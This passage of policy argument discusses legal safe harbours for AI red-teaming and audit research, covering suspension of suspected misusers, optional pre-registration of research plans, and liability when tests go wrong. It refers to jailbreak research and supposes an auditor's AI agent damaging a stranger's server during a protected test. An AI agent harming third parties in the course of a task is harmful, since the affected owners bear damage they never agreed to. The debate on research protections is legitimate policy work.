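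This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbour but less so for the technical one, because keeping an account open does preserve access. A misuser who claimed to be doing research could delay a ban for two weeks and cause a lot of harm in that time. A developer should therefore be able to suspend risky activity immediately while an independent reviewer looks at the case. To protect honest researchers, the suspension could cover only the disputed requests and have a short deadline.

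Developers could also give more weight to claims about purpose that people make before they are caught. A researcher could register a short plan in advance, as drug researchers do, and would have a dated record to point to if a filter flagged the work. A criminal could register too, but would have to give a verifiable identity and either stay within the plan or leave evidence of departing from it. Registration should be optional for low-risk tests. Otherwise, a student who stumbled on a jailbreak would have no protection for reporting it.

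A badly written safe harbour could leave injured people without a remedy. Suppose an auditor's agent damages a stranger's server during a protected test. If the auditor is immune and the developer says the auditor was responsible, the server's owner may have nobody to claim against. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours that avoid this liability gap and protect only auditors who follow established best practice. One way to avoid the gap would be for the developer to waive only its own claims against the auditor, and for insurance to cover the stranger's claims, which would remain intact.
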